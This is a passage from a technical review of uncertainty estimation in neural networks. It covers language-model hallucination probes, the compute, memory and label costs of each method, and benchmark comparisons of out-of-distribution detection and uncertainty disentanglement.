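A second version also trains small additional weight matrices, called LoRA adapters, in the layers before the probe. It is a hybrid method because the adapters change the text the model generates. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The training data included no examples from HealthBench or MATH.

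| Test set | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH (mathematical solutions) | 0.780 | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

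The probes generalized to medicine and mathematics far better than those of Dubanowska and colleagues did to SQuAD. One likely reason is their training data, about 25,000 samples from five models covering biographies, citations, court cases and many other topics. However, for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, token entropy did better than the linear probe (0.938 versus 0.918).

Linear probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on short answers than probes trained on short ones. Short answers are easier to label, but they do not replace long ones in training.

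To limit the adapters' effect on the text, Obeso and colleagues added a penalty on the KL divergence between the new and original token probabilities. With a suitable penalty weight, the smaller model's output hardly changed. The AUROC on LongFact was 0.890, still above the linear probe's 0.854.

Even the best probe misses many errors. The LoRA version for the 70B model found 72% of the false items in LongFact at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. In a test where the system stopped answering when the score was too high, reducing false answers by a meaningful amount also removed about half of the correct ones. The method also has difficulty detecting false relations between real people or places, because no single name is wrong. The labels contain errors too. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, and the labelling model found 81% of planted errors but also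 flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

### Whether probes measure the model's own uncertainty

A probe can detect errors in text that its language model did not write. Obeso and colleagues used a LoRA probe on one model to check another model's answers, and the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the probed model's own answers. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detects hallucinations on RAGTruth from the hidden states of a separate observer model, with an average AUROC of 0.859 across RAGTruth's three tasks. Pooling the tasks raised the AUROC to 0.894, partly because hallucination rates differ between tasks.

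These probes must therefore use signs of error that a different model can detect from the answer's text, and they may not measure the uncertainty of the model that generated it. The generating model's hidden states could contain additional information, but *Grounding Probes* does not test this. The approach is useful for closed models, whose hidden states are unavailable, but requires running a second model on the text.

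In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested how much hidden states add to what is visible outside the model. They built an error predictor from the question, the answer's text and format, token probabilities and agreement among samples, then measured how much adding a probe's score improved it on two cybersecurity tasks. One required the model to recall catalogue identifiers for attack techniques or software weaknesses, and an error was an identifier that does not exist. The other used multiple-choice questions.

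| Task and model | Output signals | Hidden states alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Recall, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

The gain was tiny for recall and larger for multiple choice. Llama's multiple-choice gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when the output signals also included its full written response. Probe scores reported without a baseline of output signals can therefore exaggerate what hidden states contribute.

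However, the recall task left little room for improvement. For Qwen, the identifier alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.983, and the same identifiers could occur in both the training and the test data. On multiple choice, the probe alone did better than all the output signals combined, including agreement among repeated samples. A probe can therefore be a useful substitute for sampling even when adding it to the sampled signals brings only a small gain.

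## What each component costs

A probe avoids the repeated sampling that semantic entropy requires, but training it takes labelled or sampled answers. Depending on the component, an engineer may have to retrain the network, spend more time on each prediction, use more memory, collect extra data or labels, or accept less accurate answers. The next table shows these five drawbacks for each component, with dropout and ensembles for comparison. The external methods don't change accuracy as long as the system keeps the original network's answers.

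| Component | Retraining? | Extra work per prediction | Extra memory | Data needed | Can answers get worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | No | Almost none | None | None | No |
| Variance head, evidential network | Yes | Almost none | Negligible | Training set | Yes |
| Prior network | Yes | Almost none | Negligible | Training set and unfamiliar examples | Yes |
| Posterior network | Yes | Density for each class | A density model per class | Training set | Yes |
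| Pair prediction | Yes | Larger output layer | $K^2$ outputs for $K$ classes | Two labels per input | Yes |
| DUQ | Yes | Distances to class centres | A matrix and a centre per class | Training set | Yes |
| SNGP, DUE | Yes | Variance calculation | Covariance matrix or reference points | Training set | Yes |
| DDU | Yes | Density calculation | A covariance matrix per class | Training set | Yes |
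| Mahalanobis score | No | Distances to class means | Class means and one covariance matrix | Labelled training data | No |
| Certificates, last-layer Laplace | No | Small matrix products | One matrix | Training inputs | No |
| GAPA | No | Neighbour search and variance calculation | Reference points | Training inputs | No |
| Error predictor | No | A head or a second network | Its weights | Labelled examples, preferably held out | No |
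| Gradients of all layers | No | Backward pass | Intermediate values | None for the basic score | No |
| CUPID | No | The module and a second pass through later layers | The module | Labelled training data | No |
| Language-model probe | No | A small classifier | Negligible | Labelled or repeatedly sampled answers | No |
| Dropout, ten passes | Only without dropout layers | Nine more passes | None | None | Slightly |
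| Ensemble of five | Four more networks | Four more passes | Four more networks | Training set | Rarely |

### Training and prediction times

Postels and colleagues timed several methods on one V100 graphics processor, using a ResNet-50 and CIFAR-10. One method, MIR, trains the network to reconstruct its input and then measures the density of its features. The last two columns of the table show a budget calculated from the measured times. Twenty million single-image training steps equal 400 passes through the 50,000 training images.

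| Method | Training, ms per image | Prediction, ms per image | 20 million training steps, hours | Ten million predictions, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.14 | 0.36 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| MIR | 1.34 | 0.55 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| DDU | 2.26 | 0.49 | 12.6 | 1.4 |
| SNGP | 2.47 | 0.44 | 13.7 | 1.2 |
| DUQ | 3.68 | 0.35 | 20.4 | 1.0 |
| Dropout, ten passes | 1.13 | 5.17 | 6.3 | 14.4 |

DUQ predicts as fast as an ordinary softmax network but takes 3.2 times as long to train, mainly because of its gradient penalty. For a network with $N$ weights and a batch of $B$ images, an ordinary training step takes time roughly proportional to $N \times B$. The penalty applies to every image, so it adds further time of order $N \times B$.

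Spectral normalization acts on the weights, so the computation it adds per batch does not depend on the number of images. Postels and colleagues estimate this at order $N$, about the same as passing one more image through the layers. With a batch of 128, that would add less than 1% to the computation. Yet DDU, which trains like an ordinary classifier apart from spectral normalization, took twice as long to train as softmax. The estimate ignores constant factors, and power iteration consists of many small calculations that may use a graphics processor inefficiently. MIR added only 18% to the training time. The size of its decoder, which reconstructs the input, does not depend on the size of the main network.

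### When retraining pays

Retraining saves time overall once the number of predictions exceeds

$$n = \frac{\text{extra training time}}{\text{time saved per prediction}}$$

Suppose an engineer has a network with dropout layers and considers replacing ten-pass dropout with DDU. Retraining takes 12.6 hours, or 45,200 seconds, and each prediction then takes 4.68 milliseconds less, so DDU saves time overall after about 9.7 million predictions. If the engineer has not trained any network yet, only the additional 6.3 hours of training count, and DDU saves time after 4.8 million predictions.

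Tuning can considerably raise the number of predictions needed to break even. Trying five strengths of spectral normalization takes 63 hours, which the engineer recovers only after 48 million predictions. DDU and SNGP also need residual connections, so some finished networks would need a different architecture.

Retraining may be infeasible for large networks. In *Torch-Uncertainty*, a paper on a software library for uncertainty estimation, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) trained an image transformer for 90 passes over 13.2 million images. That is 1.2 billion training steps on single images, 59 times as many as in the budget above, and they still had to fine-tune the network afterwards. They repeated the entire procedure three times to get an ensemble.

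### Components for finished networks

Bergna and colleagues measured set-up and test times for several methods on CIFAR-10. The table gives their results for a ResNet-44.

| Method | Training or set-up, seconds | Test time, seconds | Test time relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 0.761 | 1.0 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 4,980 | 0.962 | 1.3 |
| Last-layer Laplace, simplified covariance | 58.0 | 1.97 | 2.6 |
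| GAPA | 8.03 | 2.85 | 3.7 |
| SNGP | 35.0 | 2.89 | 3.8 |
| VaLLA | 16,700 | 272.9 | 359 |

GAPA takes eight seconds to set up because this only involves running the network and clustering the stored values. But its predictions take 3.7 times as long as the original network's, even though it needs only one forward pass, and this is close to the time for an ensemble of four. GAPA was much faster than an ensemble on a small two-layer network for handwritten digits, where it raised the test time from 1.24 to 2.05 seconds and the ensemble took 11.9 seconds. A more elaborate version, GAPA-Full, took 8.92 seconds.

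SNGP took 3.8 times as long as the original network in this test but 1.2 times as long in the test by Postels and colleagues. Even relative times depend on the network, the software and the hardware, so it is safer to compare methods within one study than across studies.

CUPID requires the most computation during training. In the medical experiments, Xu and Fan allowed up to 15 passes through the data for the module and up to 10 for the classifier. For sharpening photographs, they trained the module and the main network for up to 300,000 steps each, with 16 images per step. At test time, the extra computation depends on the module's position. If the module follows the last residual block of a ResNet-18, only the pooling step and the final layer have to run again. If it comes earlier, more of the network has to run twice.

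Gradient scores need no preparation. The softmax times above roughly indicate how long a backward pass through every layer takes. A training step, which includes a forward and a backward pass, took 3.2 times as long as a prediction. Standard software also sums the gradients of all images in a batch, but an uncertainty score needs a separate gradient for each image.

A linear probe needs far less computation than semantic entropy, which requires about ten complete answers to the same question. In a language model with three billion weights and hidden states of 3,072 numbers, the probe adds about 3,000 multiplications per token to the roughly three billion the model already performs.

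### Operation counts for repeated runs

Lafage and colleagues counted arithmetic operations for a time-series classifier. On one dataset, the count was 5.81 billion for the ordinary network, 23.2 billion for an ensemble of four, 58.1 billion for ten dropout passes and 93.0 billion for a Bayesian network with 16 sets of weights. The last three counts are almost exactly 4, 10 and 16 times the first.

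Measured time can differ from these counts. In the test by Postels and colleagues, ten dropout passes took 14.4 times as long as one ordinary pass. Dropout can also be much faster when it is used only at the end of the network, where Xu and Fan added a single dropout layer. The earlier layers then give the same features in every pass, so an efficient program can run them once and repeat only the end.

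Some ensembles also avoid most of the extra computation. A packed ensemble divides one network into several smaller ones that run in parallel. Lafage and colleagues counted 5.84 billion operations for a packed ensemble with four members, only 0.5% more than for a single network. The smaller members can be less accurate, however. On ImageNet, the packed ensemble reached 79.2% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for a single network and 82.2% for a full ensemble. BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, saves memory but not computation, and it used as many operations as the full ensemble of four.

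### Memory

The memory a component needs often depends on the number of classes. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so their covariance matrix contains 4.2 million numbers and takes 17 megabytes at four bytes per number. The Mahalanobis score needs one such matrix, but DDU needs one per class, which takes 168 megabytes for ten classes and 16.8 gigabytes for a thousand. The network's weights take about 100 megabytes.

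The output layer for pair prediction grows even faster. With a thousand classes, it has a million outputs, and connecting them to 2,048 features takes two billion weights, or 8.2 gigabytes. SNGP can use the same covariance matrix for every class, so with 1,024 random features the matrix takes about 4 megabytes, however many classes there are.

Bergna and colleagues name memory as GAPA's main limitation. For LLaMA-3.2-3B, they stored 12 million vectors per layer, which take up 147 gigabytes if each vector has 3,072 four-byte numbers. Clustering the vectors into 100,000 reference points reduces this to 1.2 gigabytes. Adding reference points slows predictions only moderately, because the search time grows with the logarithm of their number and the variance calculation always uses the same number of neighbours. In an experiment with handwritten digits, going from 10 to 55,000 points raised the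 set-up time from 2.7 to 455 seconds, but the test time only from 7.5 to 20 seconds.

### Data and labels

Most internal methods need only the ordinary training set. Prior networks also need examples of unfamiliar inputs, as do some detectors that combine several scores. Noise images are very easy to generate for this purpose, but examples that resemble what the network will receive in use may be hard to collect.

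The held-out set for an error predictor may need to be large, because a classifier that is right 94% of the time makes only 300 mistakes on 5,000 examples. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, needs held-out examples too, but can work with fewer. Conformal prediction also needs held-out examples. It replaces a single answer with a set or range that contains the true answer at a chosen rate.

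Pair prediction requires a second label, which can be its largest expense. If labelling an image takes ten seconds, a second label for 50,000 images takes 139 hours of human work, compared with 20.4 hours of computation to train DUQ. Medical images cost more to label because they need specialists.

The Mahalanobis score, certificates, last-layer Laplace and GAPA need the training inputs, which may be unavailable if another organisation trained the network on private data. GAPA and certificates do not need labels, so an engineer could substitute similar unlabelled inputs, but both methods would then measure distance from the substitutes.

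### Lost accuracy

Retraining can raise or lower a network's accuracy. The table's CIFAR results come from Postels and colleagues, and its results on the two medical tasks come from Xu and Fan. A dash means the study did not include that method.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Glaucoma | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.2% | 61.0% | 90.9% | 82.1% |
| Dropout | 88.5% | 61.5% | 92.1% | 76.5% |
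| SNGP | 90.3% | 61.1% | – | – |
| DDU | 88.4% | 60.9% | – | – |
| DUQ | 86.0% | Did not converge | – | – |
| Posterior network | 88.2% | 52.0% | 71.8% | 66.4% |
| Evidential network | – | – | 87.8% | 76.8% |
| Bayesian network | – | – | 91.4% | 74.2% |

Spectral normalization did not noticeably reduce accuracy here, but posterior networks lost nine percentage points on CIFAR-100 and even more on the medical images. Postels and colleagues explain that these networks train stably only with a feature vector of at most about ten numbers, which was enough for ten classes but not for a hundred.

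The medical comparison is less clear-cut because Xu and Fan trained the posterior, evidential and Bayesian networks from scratch. Their dropout network differs from the ordinary one only by a single layer with a 3% dropout rate, yet it was 5.6 points less accurate on skin lesions. Differences between training runs may therefore explain part of the other gaps too.

Evidential networks can lose much more accuracy on tasks with many classes. For example, Pandey and colleagues reported 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Lower accuracy leaves more wrong answers to filter out, which may also have contributed to the weak results of evidential and posterior networks in the ImageNet benchmark by Hofman and colleagues.

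Even a variance head can make predictions worse. When Lafage and colleagues added one to a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the network's root mean squared error rose from 5.28 to 5.69. On house prices, it rose from 2.23 to 2.32, although the average absolute error fell.

### Are internal methods cheaper?

Internal methods often need less computation than external ones at prediction time because they have no added component. An evidential network only converts its outputs differently, DUQ was as fast as softmax, and the density calculation in DDU added about 0.13 milliseconds.

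If a network is already trained, however, the time needed to retrain it outweighs this advantage. Fitting a density to its features requires one pass through the training images, which takes about 18 seconds for 50,000 images. Training an evidential network takes 6.3 hours if it trains as fast as a softmax network. If it saves 0.13 milliseconds per prediction, it makes up for the training time only after about 175 million predictions, while DUQ needs more than 500 million.

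The result is different if the engineer has to train a network anyway. An evidential network then needs little or no extra training time and takes less total time than the added density calculation from the first prediction, provided that it is accurate enough and needs no long search for a good penalty weight. DUQ still takes 14 extra hours to train and would have to make about 360 million predictions before its total time matched that of the density calculation.

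External methods can also require a lot of computation. GAPA nearly quadrupled prediction time on a ResNet-44, so an evidential output would take far less computation for a new network that will make many predictions. CUPID's module may need more passes through the data than the classifier it examines, which would offset much of the computation saved by leaving that classifier unchanged.

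## How reliable the estimates are when compared side by side

Researchers who propose an uncertainty component usually choose the network and datasets for their own tests, so results from different papers are hard to compare. Two studies, from 2022 and 2024, tested many components under the same conditions and found weaknesses that separate tests had missed. Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 add newer methods, a large image transformer and harder unfamiliar images.

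### Error ranking on corrupted images

Postels and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with each method five times on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then applied 15 kinds of corruption to the test images, such as noise and motion blur, at five severity levels. For each kind, they pooled the clean images with the corrupted images from all five levels and measured error ranking, which they call calibration. Most of the methods output a distance or a density instead of a probability, so Postels and colleagues could not measure calibration in the usual sense.

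They also tested networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. One test used corrupted photographs of real streets, and the other used images from a driving simulator. In the simulator test, the networks learned from midday scenes and were tested on scenes with a progressively lower sun or heavier rain. The table gives the AUROC for ranking errors. DCU first trains the network to recognise altered copies of the same image and then, like DDU, measures the density of the network's features.

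| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Real streets | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.750 | – | – |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| Posterior network | 0.784 | 0.743 | – | – |
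| DUQ | 0.773 | – | – | – |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

Dropout and ensembles did best overall. Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP was the only single-network method to beat softmax entropy consistently, though on simulated driving SNGP scored 0.853 and softmax entropy 0.854. DDU came last or nearly last everywhere, and its score of 0.467 on simulated driving is worse than guessing.

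### Why feature density can miss errors

An uncertainty score can detect unfamiliar images almost perfectly and still rank errors poorly. DCU separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.992, compared with 0.937 for the ensemble, but reached only 0.794 on error ranking.

An uncertainty score can detect unfamiliar images perfectly and still rank errors poorly. Suppose a test contains 500 familiar images, of which the network gets 10% wrong, and 500 unfamiliar ones, of which it gets 20% wrong. Suppose also that the score is higher for every unfamiliar image than for any familiar one, but random within each group. Its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images is 1, but its AUROC for ranking errors is only 0.60, because the network classifies 400 of the 500 unfamiliar images correctly and a third of its errors are on familiar images.

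Postels and colleagues explain that features contain information unrelated to whether the answer is right. At dusk, for example, the features of a whole street scene may change, including those of a road that the network still recognises. The network may also confuse two classes at the edge of an object, where the features look much as they did in training. With enough pixels of both kinds, density ranks errors worse than chance. SNGP avoids part of this problem because its score comes from the predicted probabilities, which reflect how close the decision was.

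The test is somewhat unfair to DDU, which is designed to measure ignorance with density and noise with softmax entropy, because Postels and colleagues scored only the density. However, density was also poor at detecting unfamiliar data, with AUROCs of 0.663 on SVHN and 0.638 on CIFAR-100 when the familiar data were CIFAR-10. The SVHN result varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.073.

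### Aleatoric and epistemic estimates that rise together

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh compared 19 methods, 18 of them on ImageNet. They left out DUQ there because it needed too much memory and trained unstably. Each ImageNet method started from the same pretrained ResNet-50 and trained for 50 more passes through the data, with five random seeds. Twelve of the methods produce a second-order distribution, which the researchers split into expected entropy and mutual information.

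For all twelve, the two estimates had a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99 on the ImageNet test images. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. A different way of splitting the uncertainty gave similar results, and so did adding corrupted images to raise the epistemic uncertainty. Estimates this highly correlated put images in nearly the same order, so a clinic could hardly use them to decide which scans to retake and which to send to a specialist.

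The formula itself contributes to this. Mutual information measures disagreement between probabilities, and probabilities that are all close to 0 or all close to 1 can differ only slightly. The next table shows two networks that distinguish two classes. Their logit gaps (the difference between the two logits) are always 1 apart, so the networks disagree equally before the softmax. Entropies are in bits.

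| Logit gaps of the two networks | Probabilities of the first class | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 38% and 62% | 0.96 | 0.044 |
| 1.5 and 2.5 | 82% and 92% | 0.54 | 0.019 |
| 3.5 and 4.5 | 97% and 99% | 0.14 | 0.003 |

Both estimates fall as the networks become more confident. If the gap between the networks varies less from image to image than their average confidence does, confidence determines how the images rank on both estimates. Mucsányi and colleagues point to a similar cause, noting that both estimates come from the same logits.

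### How much of the correlation is real

The two kinds of uncertainty may really occur together. ImageNet has fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so a network trained on it should have more uncertainty from limited training data when it classifies ambiguous images. Even perfect estimates of the two kinds would then correlate.

Mucsányi and colleagues tried to measure how much correlation the data make unavoidable. In place of the aleatoric estimate, they used the disagreement among people who had labelled each image, and they correlated this disagreement with the networks' epistemic uncertainty. The correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, far below the 0.78 to 0.99 found between the paired estimates. These figures may be too low, because a small number of labels measures disagreement imprecisely and many images are tied at zero disagreement. They make it unlikely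 that the data alone explain the higher correlations, but they do not set a firm upper limit on the data's contribution.

Another of their experiments avoids the difficulty. They trained networks on 10%, 50% or all of the CIFAR-10 training images and tested them all on the same images. A larger training set does not make the test images less ambiguous, so the average aleatoric estimate should stay the same and only the epistemic estimate should fall.

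| Method | Aleatoric, 10% of the data | Aleatoric, all data | Epistemic, 10% of the data | Epistemic, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.235 | 0.084 | 0.161 | 0.037 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.209 | 0.055 | 0.103 | 0.037 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.272 | 0.107 | 0.181 | 0.070 |
| Evidential deep learning | 1.701 | 0.716 | 0.296 | 0.083 |

The aleatoric estimates fell by 58% to 74%, about as much as the epistemic ones. For dropout, the aleatoric estimate even fell more. A real link between ambiguity and missing data cannot explain this, since the test images were the same. The estimates must have counted part of the networks' ignorance as noise. (The evidential network's epistemic estimate did shrink here, whereas Shen and colleagues found it almost constant as the training set grew.)

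### Pairing two separate components

Estimates from different parts of a network can be much less alike. Mucsányi and colleagues paired the softmax entropy of an ordinary network with a Mahalanobis score computed from its features, and the rank correlation between the two was only 0.15. DDU also takes one estimate from softmax entropy and the other from the features.

Mucsányi and colleagues count two estimates as disentangled only if their correlation is low and each tracks its own kind of uncertainty. Low correlation alone is not enough because a random number would also be uncorrelated with softmax entropy, but it would be useless as an estimate.

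For the epistemic half, they tested whether a score could distinguish ordinary ImageNet images from corrupted ones. The corruptions were at severity two out of five, which lowered accuracy by 27%. The Mahalanobis score did best, but the researchers had tuned it on corruptions of exactly this severity. At severity three, two kinds of ensemble did better, and at severities four and five it did worse than an ordinary network. DDU, which also measures feature density but had no such tuning, came last at severity two with an AUROC of 0.675. The successful pair shows that separation is possible when an engineer knows what kind of unfamiliar input to expect, but not that a Mahalanobis score will detect other kinds.

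To assess estimates of aleatoric uncertainty, Mucsányi and colleagues compared each method's score with the entropy of the labels that several people gave to the same image. Nearly all methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46, so elaborate components gained little over plain softmax entropy. The Mahalanobis score had almost no correlation, which is desirable in an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A correlation of 1 is impossible because many images have identical label entropies, and nobody knows the highest achievable value. Label disagreement is also an imperfect measure of noise, since some people may simply not know the answer.

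The results depended on the score as well as the method. Mucsányi and colleagues summarised each second-order distribution in up to fourteen ways and reported the best one for each task. With the score chosen this way, a shallow ensemble, which has one backbone and several heads, was the best of the second-order methods at detecting severity-two corruptions, but with mutual information it did no better than an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the average mutual information between its heads was below 0.001 after training on all the data, so the heads barely disagreed.

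### Estimates on shifted data

The two studies seem to disagree about whether uncertainty estimates remain useful when the data change. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that error ranking stayed almost constant as corruption increased, although accuracy fell below 25% at the highest severity. This held for every method, including MC dropout, except the Mahalanobis score. On CIFAR-10, error ranking deteriorated along with accuracy, in line with the problems Postels and colleagues reported. Even mild corruption clearly worsened calibration for several methods on CIFAR-10, while on ImageNet calibration held up and improved for some methods.

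Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet covers such a wide range of natural images that corrupted ones are less unfamiliar to the network. This is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate the effect of the dataset. The ImageNet networks also differed from the CIFAR-10 networks in architecture, and they started from pretrained weights while the CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch. Either difference could have made the ImageNet estimates more robust.

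Stable error ranking also does not keep a system safe when the network's accuracy falls. Suppose a threshold always flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If the network is right 78.5% of the time, as the ordinary network was on clean ImageNet images, about 94% of the unflagged answers are right. If its accuracy falls to 25%, only 57% are right, because the network makes far more errors and the threshold still misses 20% of them.

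The ranking of the methods also changed between datasets. For nine of thirteen measures, the rank correlation between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rankings was below 0.5.

| Measure | Correlation between the rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.659 |
| Error ranking | 0.503 |
| Detection of corrupted images | 0.368 |
| Agreement with human label disagreement | 0.013 |

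Part of this instability arises because the methods' scores are so close. On ImageNet, most scores for error ranking were within 0.014 of the ordinary network's, and chance can easily change the order at that distance. The two sets of human labels also came from different procedures. Even so, an engineer who picks a component because it did best on CIFAR-10 has little reason to expect it to do best on larger images.

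### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Hofman and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer methods and harder unfamiliar images. Their "near" images show objects that resemble ImageNet classes but belong to none of them, and their "far" images show textures, plants and animals. They used each method's own epistemic score where it had one. The credal wrapper in the table combines an ensemble's predictions into a credal set, which is a set of plausible probability distributions instead of a distribution over them.

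| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.861 | 0.890 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
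| Posterior network | 0.837 | 0.887 | 0.547 | 0.564 |
| Ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

DDU did about as well as an ensemble on CIFAR-10 but fell almost 0.10 below the ordinary network on near images for ImageNet. One possible reason is that ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, fewer than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, so the data alone cannot determine a separate covariance matrix for each class. Gillis and Trappenberg rate DDU, DUQ and DUE among the best methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. For DDU, the CIFAR-10 results support this rating, but the results on near images for ImageNet contradict it. DUQ did worse than the ordinary network even on CIFAR-10.

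SNGP did worse than the ordinary network in all four columns, although it had been the best single-network method in the error-ranking tests by Postels and colleagues. Evidential and posterior networks also did worse than the ordinary network in all four. The Laplace approximation did not help on CIFAR-10 but matched the ensemble on ImageNet.

Hofman and colleagues also tested selective prediction on ImageNet, scoring each method by its average accuracy on the remaining images as it withheld more answers. The ensemble scored 0.935, DDU 0.928, the ordinary network 0.927, SNGP 0.892 and the posterior network 0.879. This test ranks predictions by total uncertainty where a method defines it, so DDU's good result may be weak evidence about the quality of its density score.

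Even an ensemble improves little on a single network with extensive pretraining. Lafage and colleagues compared one large image transformer with an ensemble of three. The AUROC rose from 0.780 to 0.788 for near images and from 0.908 to 0.921 for far ones. If users accept an error rate of 5%, the single network can classify 64% of the test images and the ensemble 68%. A packed ensemble did slightly worse than the single network on all of these measures. The study did not include SNGP, DDU or evidential networks on this task, so it doesn't show whether those methods would improve on the single network.

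Ensembles are not the best reference for every purpose. When Lafage and colleagues had networks label every pixel of artificial street scenes, an ensemble of four raised the AUROC for unfamiliar objects from 0.813 to 0.840. But its expected calibration error was 1.58%, three times that of the ordinary network. They attribute the higher error to how they altered images during training.

The benefit of a separate epistemic estimate was also less clear in active learning than in the earlier experiments with DDU. Hofman and colleagues measured average accuracy over several rounds of labelling. In each round, an algorithm chose new examples at random, by epistemic uncertainty, by total uncertainty or by the margin between the two most probable classes.

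| Network and rule for choosing examples | Artificial tabular data | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, random | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Ordinary network, smallest margin | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| Ensemble, epistemic uncertainty | 0.783 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble, total uncertainty | 0.857 | 0.843 |
| DDU, density | 0.693 | 0.814 |

On the tabular data, using epistemic uncertainty to choose which examples to label worked much worse than choosing at random. Hofman and colleagues suspect that aleatoric uncertainty is useful because it is high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels are very informative. Mukhoti and colleagues had found the opposite with Dirty-MNIST, but almost all the digits in their pool were ambiguous, which gives a large advantage to a score that avoids noise. A separate epistemic estimate is therefore likely to help more when many of the unlabelled examples are too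 noisy to be worth labelling.

### What OOD detection can show about epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually test epistemic estimates by OOD detection, because the reference that Jürgens and colleagues used requires many new training sets, which are rarely available. Ranking errors on familiar inputs is not a good substitute, as a theorem by Hoarau shows for problems with two classes. If a predictor meets Hoarau's criterion of epistemic calibration, the spread of its second-order distribution adds no information about the label beyond the mean. On familiar data, an epistemic estimate can therefore improve on the mean prediction only if the predictor fails this criterion.

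OOD detection has the opposite weakness, because scores that do not measure ignorance can also do well. When Mucsányi and colleagues swapped the aleatoric and epistemic estimates from each second-order distribution, the aleatoric estimate almost always detected corrupted images better. Temperature scaling cannot represent ignorance, but in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues it detected near-OOD images for ImageNet about as well as the ensemble.

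The choice of unfamiliar images affects what a result means. Heavy blur removes details a person needs to recognise the object, so it raises aleatoric as well as epistemic uncertainty, and a high aleatoric score is then correct. For this reason, Mucsányi and colleagues used the human labels only for corruptions up to severity two. Images of new classes avoid this problem if they are sharp and show one object. But Hofman and colleagues' best method reached an average AUROC of only 0.806 across two such collections.

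A failure in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is easier to interpret than a success. An engineer should not rely on an uncertainty score to flag new objects if it fails to separate them from familiar ones, as the posterior network's did on ImageNet (0.547). A score that does separate them may reflect ignorance, ambiguity or some difference between the datasets that has no effect on the answer. Tests that withhold training data are more specific because they change what the network could have learned while keeping the test images the same.
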